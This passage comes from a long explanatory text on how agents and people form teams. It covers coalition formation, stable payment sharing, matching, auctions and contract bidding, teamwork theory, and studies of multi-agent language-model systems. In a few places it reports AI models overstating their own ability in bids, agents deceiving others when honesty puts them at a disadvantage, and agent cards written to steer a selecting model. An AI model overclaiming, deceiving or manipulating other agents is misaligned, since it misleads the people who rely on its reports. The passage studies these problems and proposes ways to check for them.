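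Shehory and Kraus proved that their methods stay within a fairly small factor of the best result. This guarantee can't cover groups above the size limit, since the agents never consider them. They also gave versions for agents that can belong to several groups at once, for tasks that must happen in a certain order, and for systems that agents can enter and leave. Office workers often belong to several project groups at once, but the dynamic programme above can't represent this because it puts each agent in exactly one group.

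### A program that divides school classes

Eduteams is a free system that divides a class into teams of equal size. Carles Sierra, who directs the Spanish research institute that built it, describes it in AIhub's *Team formation techniques in education* (2021). Students fill in questionnaires about their personality and abilities, and the teacher lists the abilities the task needs, with a level and an importance for each.

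A team's score has two parts, one for personality and one for ability. The personality part rises if the members' personalities differ, if at least one member is introverted, and if at least one is extroverted and prefers thinking to feeling and planning to improvising. The ability part rises if the students responsible for the required abilities have them at the level the teacher asked for. Every ability must have someone responsible for it, and every student must be responsible for at least one.

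The program starts by dividing the class into teams, then uses minimum-cost flow, a standard method, to find the best assignment of abilities within each team. It then swaps students between teams, and abilities between students, to try to improve the score. In simulations, its results were very close to optimal for medium-sized problems, such as 200 students in teams of ten. Sierra reports that conventional optimisation couldn't divide even 30 students into teams of three in a reasonable time.

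In real classes, teams formed by Eduteams did "up to 25% better" than teams formed by teachers. This is encouraging, but "up to" describes the best result, not the average. The article also doesn't report the number of classes or how the researchers measured performance. The program's near-optimal scores in simulation show only that it finds teams with high scores, and don't show whether such teams learn more. Many psychologists doubt the theories behind both questionnaires, which are Jung's personality types and Howard Gardner's separate intelligences.

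Edu2Com, from the same institute, matches teams of students to jobs and makes the worst match as good as possible instead of maximising the total. A teacher might prefer this approach for a class as well, since a program that maximises the total may put several struggling students together if the other teams gain enough from it.

### When the values are uncertain

An exact search finds the best solution according to the estimated values it is given, so when those estimates are inaccurate, it tends to pick groups whose values are overestimated. Suppose that all 10,626 possible teams of four in the class of 24 are equally good and would score 50 on average, but each team is tested only once, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will be about 69, so the program will recommend a team that seems outstanding but is no better than the rest. If the program had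 compared only 100 teams, the highest score would have been about 62, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate.

For the same reason, searching for hours to gain the last 2% of v makes little sense when the estimates are off by 10%. Better measurements would probably help more.

How much an error matters depends on where it is. In the three-agent example, {1},{2,3} is worth 9, and the two next-best divisions are worth 8. The table shows how far each value could change, with the others fixed, before another division became better:

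| Group | Estimated value | {1},{2,3} is no longer best if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | below 2 |
| {2} | 2 | above 4 |
| {3} | 2 | above 3 |
| {1,2} | 6 | above 7 |
| {1,3} | 4 | above 7 |
| {2,3} | 6 | below 5 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | above 9 |

The estimate for {1,3} could be three points too low without changing the choice, so there is little reason to measure it again. An error of just over one point in the value of {2,3} would change the choice.

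Several small errors can do the same. If {1} and {2,3} are each worth half a point less than the estimates and {1,2,3} half a point more, then {1},{2,3} is worth 8 and the full group 8.5. None of these errors would have mattered alone. A selector should therefore test a solution against many errors at once:

1. Estimate how large the errors in v are, for example by testing some groups several times.
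2. Add random errors of that size to all the values, search again, and repeat this a few hundred times. In the three-agent example, errors with a standard deviation of 1 would leave {1},{2,3} ahead of the full group in only about 72% of the runs.
3. Count how often each group appears in the best solution. A group that appears nearly every time is a safe choice. If many different solutions win, the data can't distinguish between them, and the selector can choose the cheapest or most convenient one.
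4. Spend any further trials on the groups that decide between the leading solutions.
5. Try a few groups that the search ignored. Sandholm and colleagues point out that leaving out even one group can make the result arbitrarily worse, and adding errors to the known values won't reveal this.
6. Test the chosen groups on new tasks, alongside groups from a simple greedy search and groups chosen at random. The scores that led to their selection are probably too high, so they can't serve as the test.

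## Letting members choose, and keeping the group together

The search methods described so far assume that agents stay where the program puts them. Software agents that share an owner usually do, but freelancers, students and software agents with different owners may leave for a group that suits them better.

In the three-agent example, the best division had agent 1 earning 3 alone while agents 2 and 3 earned 6 together. Suppose agent 2 takes 2.5 of the 6 and agent 3 takes 3.5. Agents 1 and 2 then have 5.5 between them but could earn 6 as a pair, so both can gain by leaving agent 3 out. If agent 2 takes between 3 and 4 instead, nobody can do better by leaving. After finding the best division, a planner still has to share the earnings in a way that keeps the groups together, and sometimes this is impossible.

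### Blocking groups and the core

Let xᵢ be what agent i receives. A group S is a blocking group if v(S) is more than its members now receive in total, because they could then leave, work together and all be better off. The core is the set of ways to share the proceeds that leave no blocking group:

sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every possible group S

Suppose that three designers, Lena, Marco and Nils, earn nothing alone, 6 as any pair and 8 as a trio. A planner would choose the trio. To stop every pair from leaving, the payments must satisfy three conditions:

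- Lena + Marco ≥ 6
- Lena + Nils ≥ 6
- Marco + Nils ≥ 6

Each person appears in two of the conditions, so adding the conditions shows that twice the total must be at least 18. The three would need at least 9 together, but they earn only 8, so the core is empty.

The designers could haggle forever. If they split the 8 equally, each gets 2.67, so Lena and Marco leave and take 3 each. Nils, left with nothing, offers Marco 4 of the 6 they could earn together. That leaves Lena with nothing, so she offers Nils 3, which is more than the 2 he would keep with Marco, and Marco then needs a new partner. The Shapley value also gives an equal split here, so a fair division may not be stable.

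A sponsor could keep the trio together by adding 1 to its earnings, enough to give each member 3. A contract that charges a fee for leaving could also work. Under the equal split, a pair gets 5.33 in total but could earn 6 by leaving, so a fee of 0.67 per departing pair removes the gain.

The core is never empty if v has increasing returns, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller part of it. Paying each member what they added when they joined is then stable, whatever the order of joining. Greedy search, however, is reliable under the opposite condition, diminishing returns. Agents A, B and C from the coverage example solve 7, 6 and 5 problems alone but only 9 together. If each could sell its solutions to a separate client, they would earn a total of 18 apart, and no division of 9 could persuade all three to stay. If they have only one client, who pays once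 for each solved problem, leaving is worth much less. In these conditions, v is what a group could earn after leaving, which a planner who has only measured teams' performance inside the organisation may not know.

### When members care only about their teammates

Students in a class project usually have no money to share, but they do care who is on their team. Game theorists call this a hedonic game. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and doesn't care how everyone else is divided. There are several notions of stability:

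- **Core stability:** no set of agents would all prefer to leave and form their own group.
- **Nash stability:** no agent would prefer to work alone or move to another existing group, even one that doesn't want it.
- **Individual stability:** no agent would prefer to work alone or to move to a group that it could join without making any member worse off.

A division can be Nash-stable without being core-stable. Suppose Lena prefers working with Marco to working with Nils, Marco prefers Nils to Lena, and Nils prefers Lena to Marco. All three would rather work in a pair than in the trio, and in the trio than alone. No division is core-stable. If Lena and Marco pair up, Marco and Nils would both rather work together. If they do, Nils and Lena would rather work together, and then Lena and Marco would again. The trio isn't core-stable either, because any two members would rather leave together.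 But it is Nash-stable, because a member who left by themselves would have to work alone, so it can last as long as no two members can arrange to leave together.

Nash stability can also be impossible. If a student wants to work with a mentor who prefers to work alone, the student joins whenever they are apart and the mentor leaves whenever they are together. Working apart is still individually stable, because the mentor would refuse the student.

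Some kinds of preference guarantee a Nash-stable division, in which no agent would gain by moving to another group on its own. Suppose any two agents give each other the same rating, and each agent values a group by adding up its ratings of the other members. When an agent moves to a group it prefers, the total value that all agents place on their own groups rises by twice that agent's gain. The total can't rise forever, so the moves eventually stop at a Nash-stable division. The core can still be empty, which means that every division has some set of agents who would all be better off forming a group of their own.

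In general, even telling whether a stable division exists is hard. If each agent lists the groups it would accept, this is NP-hard for all three notions of stability, as is finding the best team in a network. If agents add up ratings instead, telling whether any division is in the core is harder still, because a program has to find a division and also check that no group would leave it.

### Matching two sides

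Pairing applicants with firms is much easier. A method called deferred acceptance always finds a stable result:

1. Each applicant applies to their favourite firm.
2. Each firm provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next firm on their lists. A firm can drop the applicant it is holding for a better one.
4. The process ends when no rejected applicant has a firm left to try.

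If an applicant prefers another firm to the one they end up with, that firm has already turned them down for someone it likes better. Matching five applicants with five firms takes at most 25 applications. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences, although firms sometimes can.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested matching with five language-model agents on each side. They ran each combination of model, preferences and setting, such as a job market or school admissions, 100 times. Deferred acceptance gave stable results in at least 86% of runs in every combination. When randomly paired agents negotiated freely instead, no combination was stable in more than 60% of runs. Letting the applicants choose whom to talk to helped in a few cases, but most combinations were still below 70%.

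The agents reported their true preferences 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. The agents' rate may be high because they recognised a famous procedure from their training data. Under another procedure in which honesty is equally safe, the rate for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower, mostly between 70% and 90%.

Language models have more trouble when groups can be any size. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all from 2023 or 2024, play hedonic games. The models reached Nash-stable divisions in 41.8% of games with ordinary instructions and 73.2% when given a step-by-step procedure for comparing groups.

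Guo and colleagues' result is probably weak evidence about how to form useful teams. Their formula takes the group's best score for each skill, subtracts a cost that grows with the group's size, and splits the result equally. Under this formula, the strongest member of any group would earn more alone. In the paper's own example, two agents get 0.10 each as a pair but would get about 0.3 each alone. The only division that could be stable is therefore the one in which everyone works alone.

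### Announcing a task and taking bids

Agents can also form groups around tasks without anyone working out the value of every group. The best-known procedure is the Contract Net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith introduced in 1980. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for language-model agents:

1. A manager announces the task to all candidates, with its requirements and how the manager will judge bids.
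2. Each candidate compares the task with its own abilities and sends a bid with its expected time, its confidence and the resources it needs.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, or parts of it to several bidders.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result.

A winner can act as manager for part of the job and announce it to others, so a team can grow as the work requires.

The manager has to rely on what the bidders say about themselves. If the most confident bidder wins and gets paid regardless of the result, every bidder has a reason to exaggerate. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) lists the lack of any check on claimed abilities among the protocol's main weaknesses. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that a language model's skills are hard to compare, because they are often a matter of quality and the same model may succeed one time and fail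 the next.

Auction rules can give agents a reason to report their costs truthfully. Suppose a job would cost three agents $40, $50 and $70, and each bids its true cost. If the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, the first agent gets $50. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it has no reason to misstate its cost.

To discourage exaggerated claims of ability, the manager can pay only for success and charge a penalty for failure. If an attempt costs c, the penalty is f and the chance of success is p, an agent breaks even with a bid of

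b = (c + f(1 − p)) / p

If a job costs $1 to attempt and failure carries a $2 penalty, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs to be paid $1.75 per success to break even, and one that succeeds half the time needs $4. If the weaker agent pretends to be the stronger one and wins the job at $1.75, it loses about $1.13 per job on average.

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proves that in an auction of this general kind, honest reporting is a bidder's best strategy whatever the others bid. The proof assumes that a bidder would learn nothing more about the task from rivals' bids, and the guarantee weakens the more a bidder could learn from them. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) proves that no method can always assign tasks efficiently while also balancing the work among workers in the long run and giving no one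 a reason to lie.

### Agents that misjudge themselves

Even an honest bidder may be wrong about what it can do. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to predict their success on 93 programming tasks and the number of tokens they would use. They turned each prediction into a bid with the break-even formula and compared it with randomly drawn price limits. A model won when its bid was low enough. Three of the models succeeded equally often, but their bids did very differently:

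| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5% |

A manager using these bids would choose Gemini most of the time, largely because it underestimated its costs and overestimated its chances of success. GPT-5.2 lost nearly every auction because its bids understated how well it would do.

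Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models bid for 50 tasks. It solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another. The same models solved 27 when GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks, and the market solved 28 when the bidders first saw a summary of their past success and overconfidence. Because two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, these results don't show whether bidding works better or worse than central assignment. The tools mattered more, since GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

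A manager can correct for overconfidence by comparing each bidder's past predictions with its results. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) presents an auction that adjusts the bidders' confidence before awarding a task. On five benchmarks, the auction matched or beat both using a single model and other ways of choosing among the same models.

### Finding candidates and checking their claims

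In Contract Net, the manager already knows whom to ask, but an agent on the open internet first has to find candidates. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol in which a provider publishes an "agent card", a small file that describes an agent's skills and how to contact it. The protocol doesn't specify how to find the cards. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Organisations may list many more agents in private directories.

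A provider can sign its agent's card to show who published it and that nobody has altered it, but the signature doesn't show that the agent can do what the card describes. A language model often reads the cards and picks the agent, so providers have a reason to write cards that influence its choice. One provider wrote that its agent "should be the top recommendation". Two reviewers judged from the text that 28 of the 310 cards were suspicious or malicious, but they didn't test the agents.

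Several newer directories address parts of this problem:

- *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a distributed directory that a client can search by skill and subject. Publishers can attach signatures and evaluations, but don't have to.
- AgentFacts, a format that *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) discusses, separates a provider's own claims from those that a third party has confirmed.
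- *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a search service that leaves out agents whose registration has expired or that a registry has revoked.
- *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) suggests testing an agent on the skill it claims, for example by giving it texts whose sentiment it should classify.

Only the last of these measures ability directly, and a short test may not resemble the job. A work record is better evidence if it comes from similar work. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. A single score would rank this agent near the top for a security audit, though nothing in its record shows that it can do one. The paper proposes separate reputations for different kinds of work. The agent could start with low-risk audits under expert review and build a record there.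 A good newcomer would still need someone to give it those first jobs.

Reputation can also discourage lying. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents deceived others when honesty put them at a disadvantage, and argues that marketplaces should punish dishonesty with reputation penalties.

None of this helps if the buyer doesn't compare the candidates. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. The best models came close to the ideal result only when their search turned up the right businesses, and they did much worse as the market grew. A manager that waits for a deadline before reading any bids would at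 least stop rewarding speed.

Awarding the task also doesn't settle who is responsible if it goes wrong, especially when the winner hands part of it to someone else. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating a task should include specifying the new agent's authority and who is accountable for the result. Contract Net's four steps cover neither, and the paper's framework is a proposal for future protocols.

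### How people choose their teammates

Gómez-Zará, DeChurch and Contractor (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Team-Assembly Systems*, reviewed 126 studies of software for forming human teams and distinguished four types of team:

| Type of team | How it forms |
|---|---|
| Self-assembled | People use the system to find and choose one another |
| Staffed | One person, such as a manager, sets the criteria and tries out possible teams |
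| Optimised | The system forms the teams by given criteria |
| Augmented | The system suggests teammates, and people decide |

People who choose their own teammates tend to pick people they already know or who are similar to them, which makes their teams less diverse. If friends have the same training, their team may lack the differences in expertise that usually help. Language models may choose differently. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with a conscientious personality mostly chose vigilant or open-minded candidates over conscientious ones. The candidates had equal abilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether these choices improved the teams.

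Free choice can also produce very unequal teams. Suppose four students have abilities of 9, 8, 3 and 2, and everyone wants the strongest partner. The two strongest students pair up, leaving the other two together, and the teams' totals are 17 and 5. A teacher would probably prefer to pair 9 with 2 and 8 with 3, so that both teams total 11. But the two strongest students would then be a blocking group, because both would rather work with each other than with their assigned partners.

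On the other hand, people work harder in teams they have chosen. In their review *Team Assembly*, Twyman and Contractor (2019) report that members of assigned teams may be less committed, and that self-assembled teams of friends and acquaintances tend to outperform assigned ones. For the second point they cite one study, from 1997. Friends also already know one another's strengths and habits, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from having a choice.

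Familiarity seems to help only up to a point. Twyman and Contractor cite evidence that teams with some shared history are more creative and productive, but that performance suffers when the same people keep working together without newcomers. In two American funding programmes for interdisciplinary research, the members of successful teams had worked together before but drew on different bodies of research. Software that recommends teammates could look for the same combination, for example by suggesting former colleagues from other fields. Members would still choose their teammates, so they might keep the motivation that comes from choosing. Few studies have tested whether such recommendations improve a team's work.

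People can also try each other out. Twyman and Contractor describe "dating" collaborations, in which strangers do a small project together before committing to a long one. Each trial helps the two people decide whether to continue and lets a program measure how well they work together. Twenty people would need 19 rounds for everyone to work with everyone else, so a program would have to choose which pairs to try, and people would have to accept a few partners they wouldn't have picked.

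## Dividing the work and deciding who directs it

Members of a group need more than a shared goal to combine their separate efforts into one piece of work. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast drivers who set out together in a convoy with drivers in ordinary traffic, who aren't a team even though they act at the same time and road signs coordinate them. The theory of joint intentions is an attempt to define what makes the convoy a team.

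### What a team shares besides a goal

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy of two drivers in which A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Even if each intends to do this for as long as the other does, and both know it, the convoy can still break up. If A realises halfway that A doesn't know where B lives, A has no reason to lead and may speed off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop, B may be afraid to pull over in case A misunderstands.

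A convoy that holds together needs a joint commitment. Members are jointly committed to a goal p if:

- they mutually believe that p has not happened yet;
- they mutually believe that all of them want it to happen;
- until they mutually believe that p has happened, is impossible or no longer matters, each of them keeps p as at least a "weak goal".

Members mutually believe something when they all believe it, believe that the others believe it, and so on. A member with a weak goal to achieve p either still wants p, or has found out that p has happened or is impossible and wants everyone to know.

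Under the weak goal, when a member discovers that p is impossible, its commitment to p is replaced by a commitment to tell the others, which lasts until they know. Teammates can then carry on without constantly checking on one another, because each can rely on the others to report if the effort has become pointless. A simpler definition, in which everyone keeps wanting p until they all agree to stop, would not work, because an agent that discovers p is impossible has to give it up at once, before anyone else knows.

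Joint intentions specify when members have to talk, but leave largely open who does what. The SharedPlans theory, which Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed in the 1990s from earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner, adds a plan in which members agree on a "recipe", a set of actions that together achieve the goal. For each action, some member or subgroup is able to do it and intends to. The plan can start incomplete, with some steps vague or unassigned, as long as the members are committed to filling the gaps. They also intend that their teammates succeed, which gives them a reason to help with parts of the job that aren't theirs.

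### A scout that says nothing

Suppose four robot trucks carrying medicine wait at a junction while a scout checks the mountain road ahead. The scout finds that a landslide has closed the road, so it gives up and drives off to recharge without telling the trucks. This would be reasonable if the scout were working alone, since it can't check a road it can't drive along. But the trucks go on waiting. After two hours, one of them takes the silence to mean the road is clear, drives ahead and gets stuck.

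Under a joint commitment, the scout would have to make sure the trucks knew the road was unusable before it did anything else. With a shared plan, the trucks would also know that only one step of the recipe had failed, so they could look for another road instead of going home.

Levesque and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that members can always get a message through, but a scout that has fallen into a ravine cannot send one. They suggested giving the commitment an expiry date as one way to handle this.

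Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes agents that flew simulated combat helicopters without such commitments. Programmers had written their coordination by hand, case by case. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the orders assigned no one to scout, and again everyone waited. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it. The programmers first tried adding a special instruction for each failure, but they had to see a failure before they could fix it, and new ones kept appearing as the missions grew.

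Tambe's alternative was STEAM, a set of about 300 rules for teamwork in general. It builds on joint intentions and resembles SharedPlans. Each agent explicitly records which activities belong to the whole team or to a subteam, and who takes part in them. The agents communicate to set up a joint intention and to end it. They also monitor whether the members responsible for each part can still do it, and reorganise the team if not. The same rules coordinated attack helicopters, transport missions with up to 16 pilots and a team in a simulated football tournament.

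The different ways in which the scout can fail need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| The scout finds the road closed and leaves | A duty to tell the others |
| The scout crashes | A deadline, after which someone else takes over the scouting |
| The scout reports, but the trucks are busy and miss the message | An acknowledgement, and a second attempt if none comes |
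| Nobody received the job of scouting | A check before departure that every part has someone responsible |

Reporting everything to everyone would also be a mistake, since messages take time and, in a battle, can give away a position. STEAM's agents therefore weigh the cost of a message against the cost of poor coordination. In its simplest form, the reasoning is that an agent should speak if

(chance that the others don't know) × (cost if they don't) > cost of the message

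If sending a message takes one minute and not knowing about the landslide would delay the trucks by 120 minutes, the scout should report it unless the scout is more than 99% sure that they already know.

Language-model agents can follow similar rules if someone writes them down. An assignment can state what counts as finished, what counts as impossible, whom to tell in either case and how long the others will wait. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a version of this for whole teams of agents, each run by a different researcher. The teams record failed approaches in a shared wiki, together with the obstacle, such as a numerical counterexample, so that no other team repeats them. They also meet on a forum every four hours to discuss unverified ideas. The forum's rules favour direct replies over status reports, because agents on unstructured message boards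 tend to announce things without answering one another.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, catalogued what goes wrong in teams of language models. They read 150 records of teams at work and grouped the problems as they found them, without starting from a list of failures. Several people then labelled the same records independently, discussed their disagreements and sharpened the definitions. Their final agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the categories to more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems.

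| Where the problem lies | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Design of the system | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying one's role; repeating finished steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Work between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring a teammate's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
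| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The list includes the silent scout's failure, as withholding information. It was one of the rarest types, at under 1% of failures, although a reader can easily miss a fact that an agent never mentioned. Repeating finished steps was the most common, at about 16%. Not knowing when to stop made up another 12%. Joint intentions cover this too, since members who never establish that the goal has been achieved may keep working on it.

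The catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast, because the models are old by now and newer ones probably fail in different proportions. A single agent can also repeat steps or ignore its instructions, so not all of these failures come from working in a team. The labels describe what went wrong in a conversation, but to find the cause, a designer would have to change one thing and run the team again.

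### Dividing the work and naming a lead

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, distinguish two ways to split a job, using medical diagnosis as an example. A designer can divide it by field, with one agent acting as the cardiologist and another as the radiologist, and then combine their opinions. The designer can also divide it by step, with each agent handling one step of a standard procedure. Dividing by field lets the system call on only the experts a case needs and lets them debate. Dividing by step makes the work predictable, which makes it easier to find where an error arose and to check that the system followed the rules. Some medical systems combine the two.

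In current products from OpenAI and Anthropic, a lead agent divides the task, creates subagents to do the parts, and assembles the results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on a programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the scores differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. A user could instead spend the extra money on having one agent reason for longer.

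Other teams have no lead. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, whether teams did better with or without one depended on the task. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that agents that chose their own work interfered with one another, while those with preassigned work had to wait for slow teammates.

Anthropic's experiment in which 10 to 80 agents built a fantasy game also tested whether it helps to tell the agents how to organise. The agents shared a forum and a store of code, and each group worked under one of three instructions:

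- form teams and work together;
- form particular kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing;
- take assignments from one agent, the CEO.

The choice of instruction made little difference. Under all three, the games ran at unplayable speeds, had incomprehensible interfaces, and were very hard to learn.

The model mattered far more. To see how closely the agents worked together, the researchers measured how much of each file came from other agents. Suppose an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 20% of the first and 90% of the second. The measure averages these two figures, giving more weight to the file that the agent mostly wrote:

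(0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 90%) / 0.9 ≈ 28%

An agent that shares no files scores zero, and the newer models except Sonnet 5 avoided conflicts mainly by sharing very little. The older models' agents often abandoned their changes when those changes conflicted.

Neither the amount of sharing nor the proportion of merged changes measures quality. The games show that a group can merge nearly everything it writes and still produce something nobody wants to play. The agents could tell right away whether a change conflicted with someone else's, but not whether the game was fun.

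The CEO's failure also shows that naming a lead doesn't produce a good division of the work. The coding teams with preassigned functions and the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem all started from a list of exactly defined parts. No such list exists for a fantasy game, so the CEO would have had to invent one, and probably knew no better than the others what the game needed.

### Teams that learn how to organise

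Pappu and colleagues had teams learn how to hold a discussion. In their Self-Organizing Agent Teams, from September 2026, the members stay the same while the strategy changes. A strategy is a series of phases, each specifying who takes part, for how many rounds, with what instructions, and whether the members who sat out receive a summary. It can also give a member a lasting role, such as auditor. It doesn't divide up any particular problem in advance, so the members have to do that as they talk.

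The mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It learned from 15 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, as follows:

1. The team starts with an ordinary debate. Each member solves the problem alone, they exchange views for two rounds, and then they vote.
2. The member with the best record on the training problems, o3-mini, reads the transcripts and results. It proposes up to three changed strategies, and the team tries each of them on the problem. This happens six times per problem, so the 15 problems can produce up to 270 strategies.
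3. If a strategy solves the problem, the team tries it unchanged on five other training problems. The results guide later proposals.
4. A separate copy of o3-mini rejects strategies that contain answers, facts or methods specific to the problem they came from.
5. A program picks up to ten strategies that together solve as many training problems as possible. These are then frozen, and the team learns nothing more.
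6. On a new problem, the team runs every strategy and writes a solution under each. o3-mini checks all the solutions for errors and picks the one with the best support.

DeepSeek-V3's unusual derivations sometimes covered cases that the other members had missed, but they also contained errors. In one strategy, all three members therefore set out their reasoning first, and then o3-mini and Claude recalculate the disputed steps without DeepSeek. In another, each member proposes a different method and pursues it as far as it can, and then the members compare their results.

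The discussions sometimes produced answers that no member had found alone. On one contest problem, all three members were wrong at first. o3-mini had used the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and physics benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best member, one attempt | 48.8% |
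| Ordinary debate among the three models | 52.7% |
| Three copies of o3-mini with the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| One agent going through the same phases, on about the same budget | 58.7% |
| Coverage of the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Self-organising team | 66.7% |

The strategies worked well only when the members were different models, since three copies of o3-mini using them did no better than one copy with the whole budget. The comparison with coverage favors the team, which wrote up to ten solutions per problem, while coverage counts only one answer from each of the three members. The team led a single agent on an equal budget by about 8 points on average, but the lead was 17.5 points on the 2025 edition of the contest, 2.7 on the 2026 edition and zero on a harder contest. The average lead is uncertain because each contest has so few problems.

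The researchers used older models because stronger ones already solve nearly everything on several of these benchmarks. The strategies also depend on which models are in the group. Some reduce the influence of whichever agent holds DeepSeek's place, which would be a mistake if a stronger model took that place. A manager who replaced a member would probably have to repeat the training.

### When a team can recognise a good answer

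A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, learned its own strategies for questions on science, general knowledge and logic. It gained much less, averaging 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for one agent on the same budget and 79.6% for coverage.

At least one of the team's solutions was right on 87.9% of the questions, but Gemini, which acted as judge, often selected a wrong one. In mathematics, too, a perfect judge would have raised the score from 66.7% to 75.2%.

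Pappu and colleagues attribute the difference to demonstrability, a term from organisational psychology for how easily members can recognise a correct answer once someone has proposed it. Members can usually point out a wrong step in a calculation, but those who don't already know the relevant chemistry may be unable to tell a wrong claim about it from a right one.

To measure demonstrability, they took pairs of solutions that the teams had written to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and asked ten other models to pick the right one. The models succeeded more often on the benchmarks where the team had gained more over its best member. The correlation between the two rankings of the eight benchmarks was 0.90, and it stayed at 0.86 or above whichever benchmark they left out.

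That is a strong correlation, but all five mathematics and physics benchmarks came from one team and the remaining three from the other. Any other difference between the teams or their subjects could contribute to it. A better test would make answers easier to check within a single subject, for example by requiring a source for every claim, and see whether that increased the team's gain.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. Its agents had no assigned roles and communicated only through a shared directory. On a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a group of k agents solved as many tasks as 4k agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the group. Four agents also wrote a program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy in 1,957 bytes. The previous record was 2,461 bytes,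 and the best of four agents working separately needed 3,160.

If an agent reads in the shared directory that a teammate has cut 200 bytes, it can verify the result immediately and start from there. Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress or the budget is small. Group members may then spend effort reading one another's ideas without learning which are worth following. For tasks like the digit program, a group may need little more organisation than a shared folder and a scoring program. When nobody can score the work, it may matter more who judges it than who leads the group.

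### Fitting the organisation to the task

Even when a task has checkable answers, members who share everything from the start can all follow the same poor idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call this getting stuck in an "idea basin". Drawing on research about human organisations, they designed a system for research-level mathematics that looks for alternative approaches before settling on one, then has a team check each promising answer.

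They compared three ways of organising agents that all ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, using 23 of the hardest problems from a collection based on recent mathematics papers:

| Organisation | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organisation | 78% | 18 |

These are large differences for a change of organisation with the same model. But there were only 23 problems, and the phased organisation solved five more than the ordinary team. Even if it solved every problem the team did plus those five, two equally good systems would differ that one-sidedly about 6% of the time. Its lead over independent agents is ten problems, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

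In another test, Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams to work on ProgramLab tasks. Which structure scored higher depended on the task, and the difference was as large as 13 points. One plausible reason is that separate teams pursue several ideas for longer, while a single group spreads a useful discovery faster. If so, separate teams should suit problems where the obvious approach is usually wrong, and a single group those where each step forward is easy to recognise and build on. An organiser who isn't sure which kind of problem it is could start with separate teams and merge them once one has a result that the others can check.

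## Pooling knowledge and deferring to the member who knows best

A group often has to bring out its members' knowledge by talking, because no member has a result that the others can easily check. Each may know a few facts that the others don't, or one may know the subject far better than the rest.

### The hidden profile

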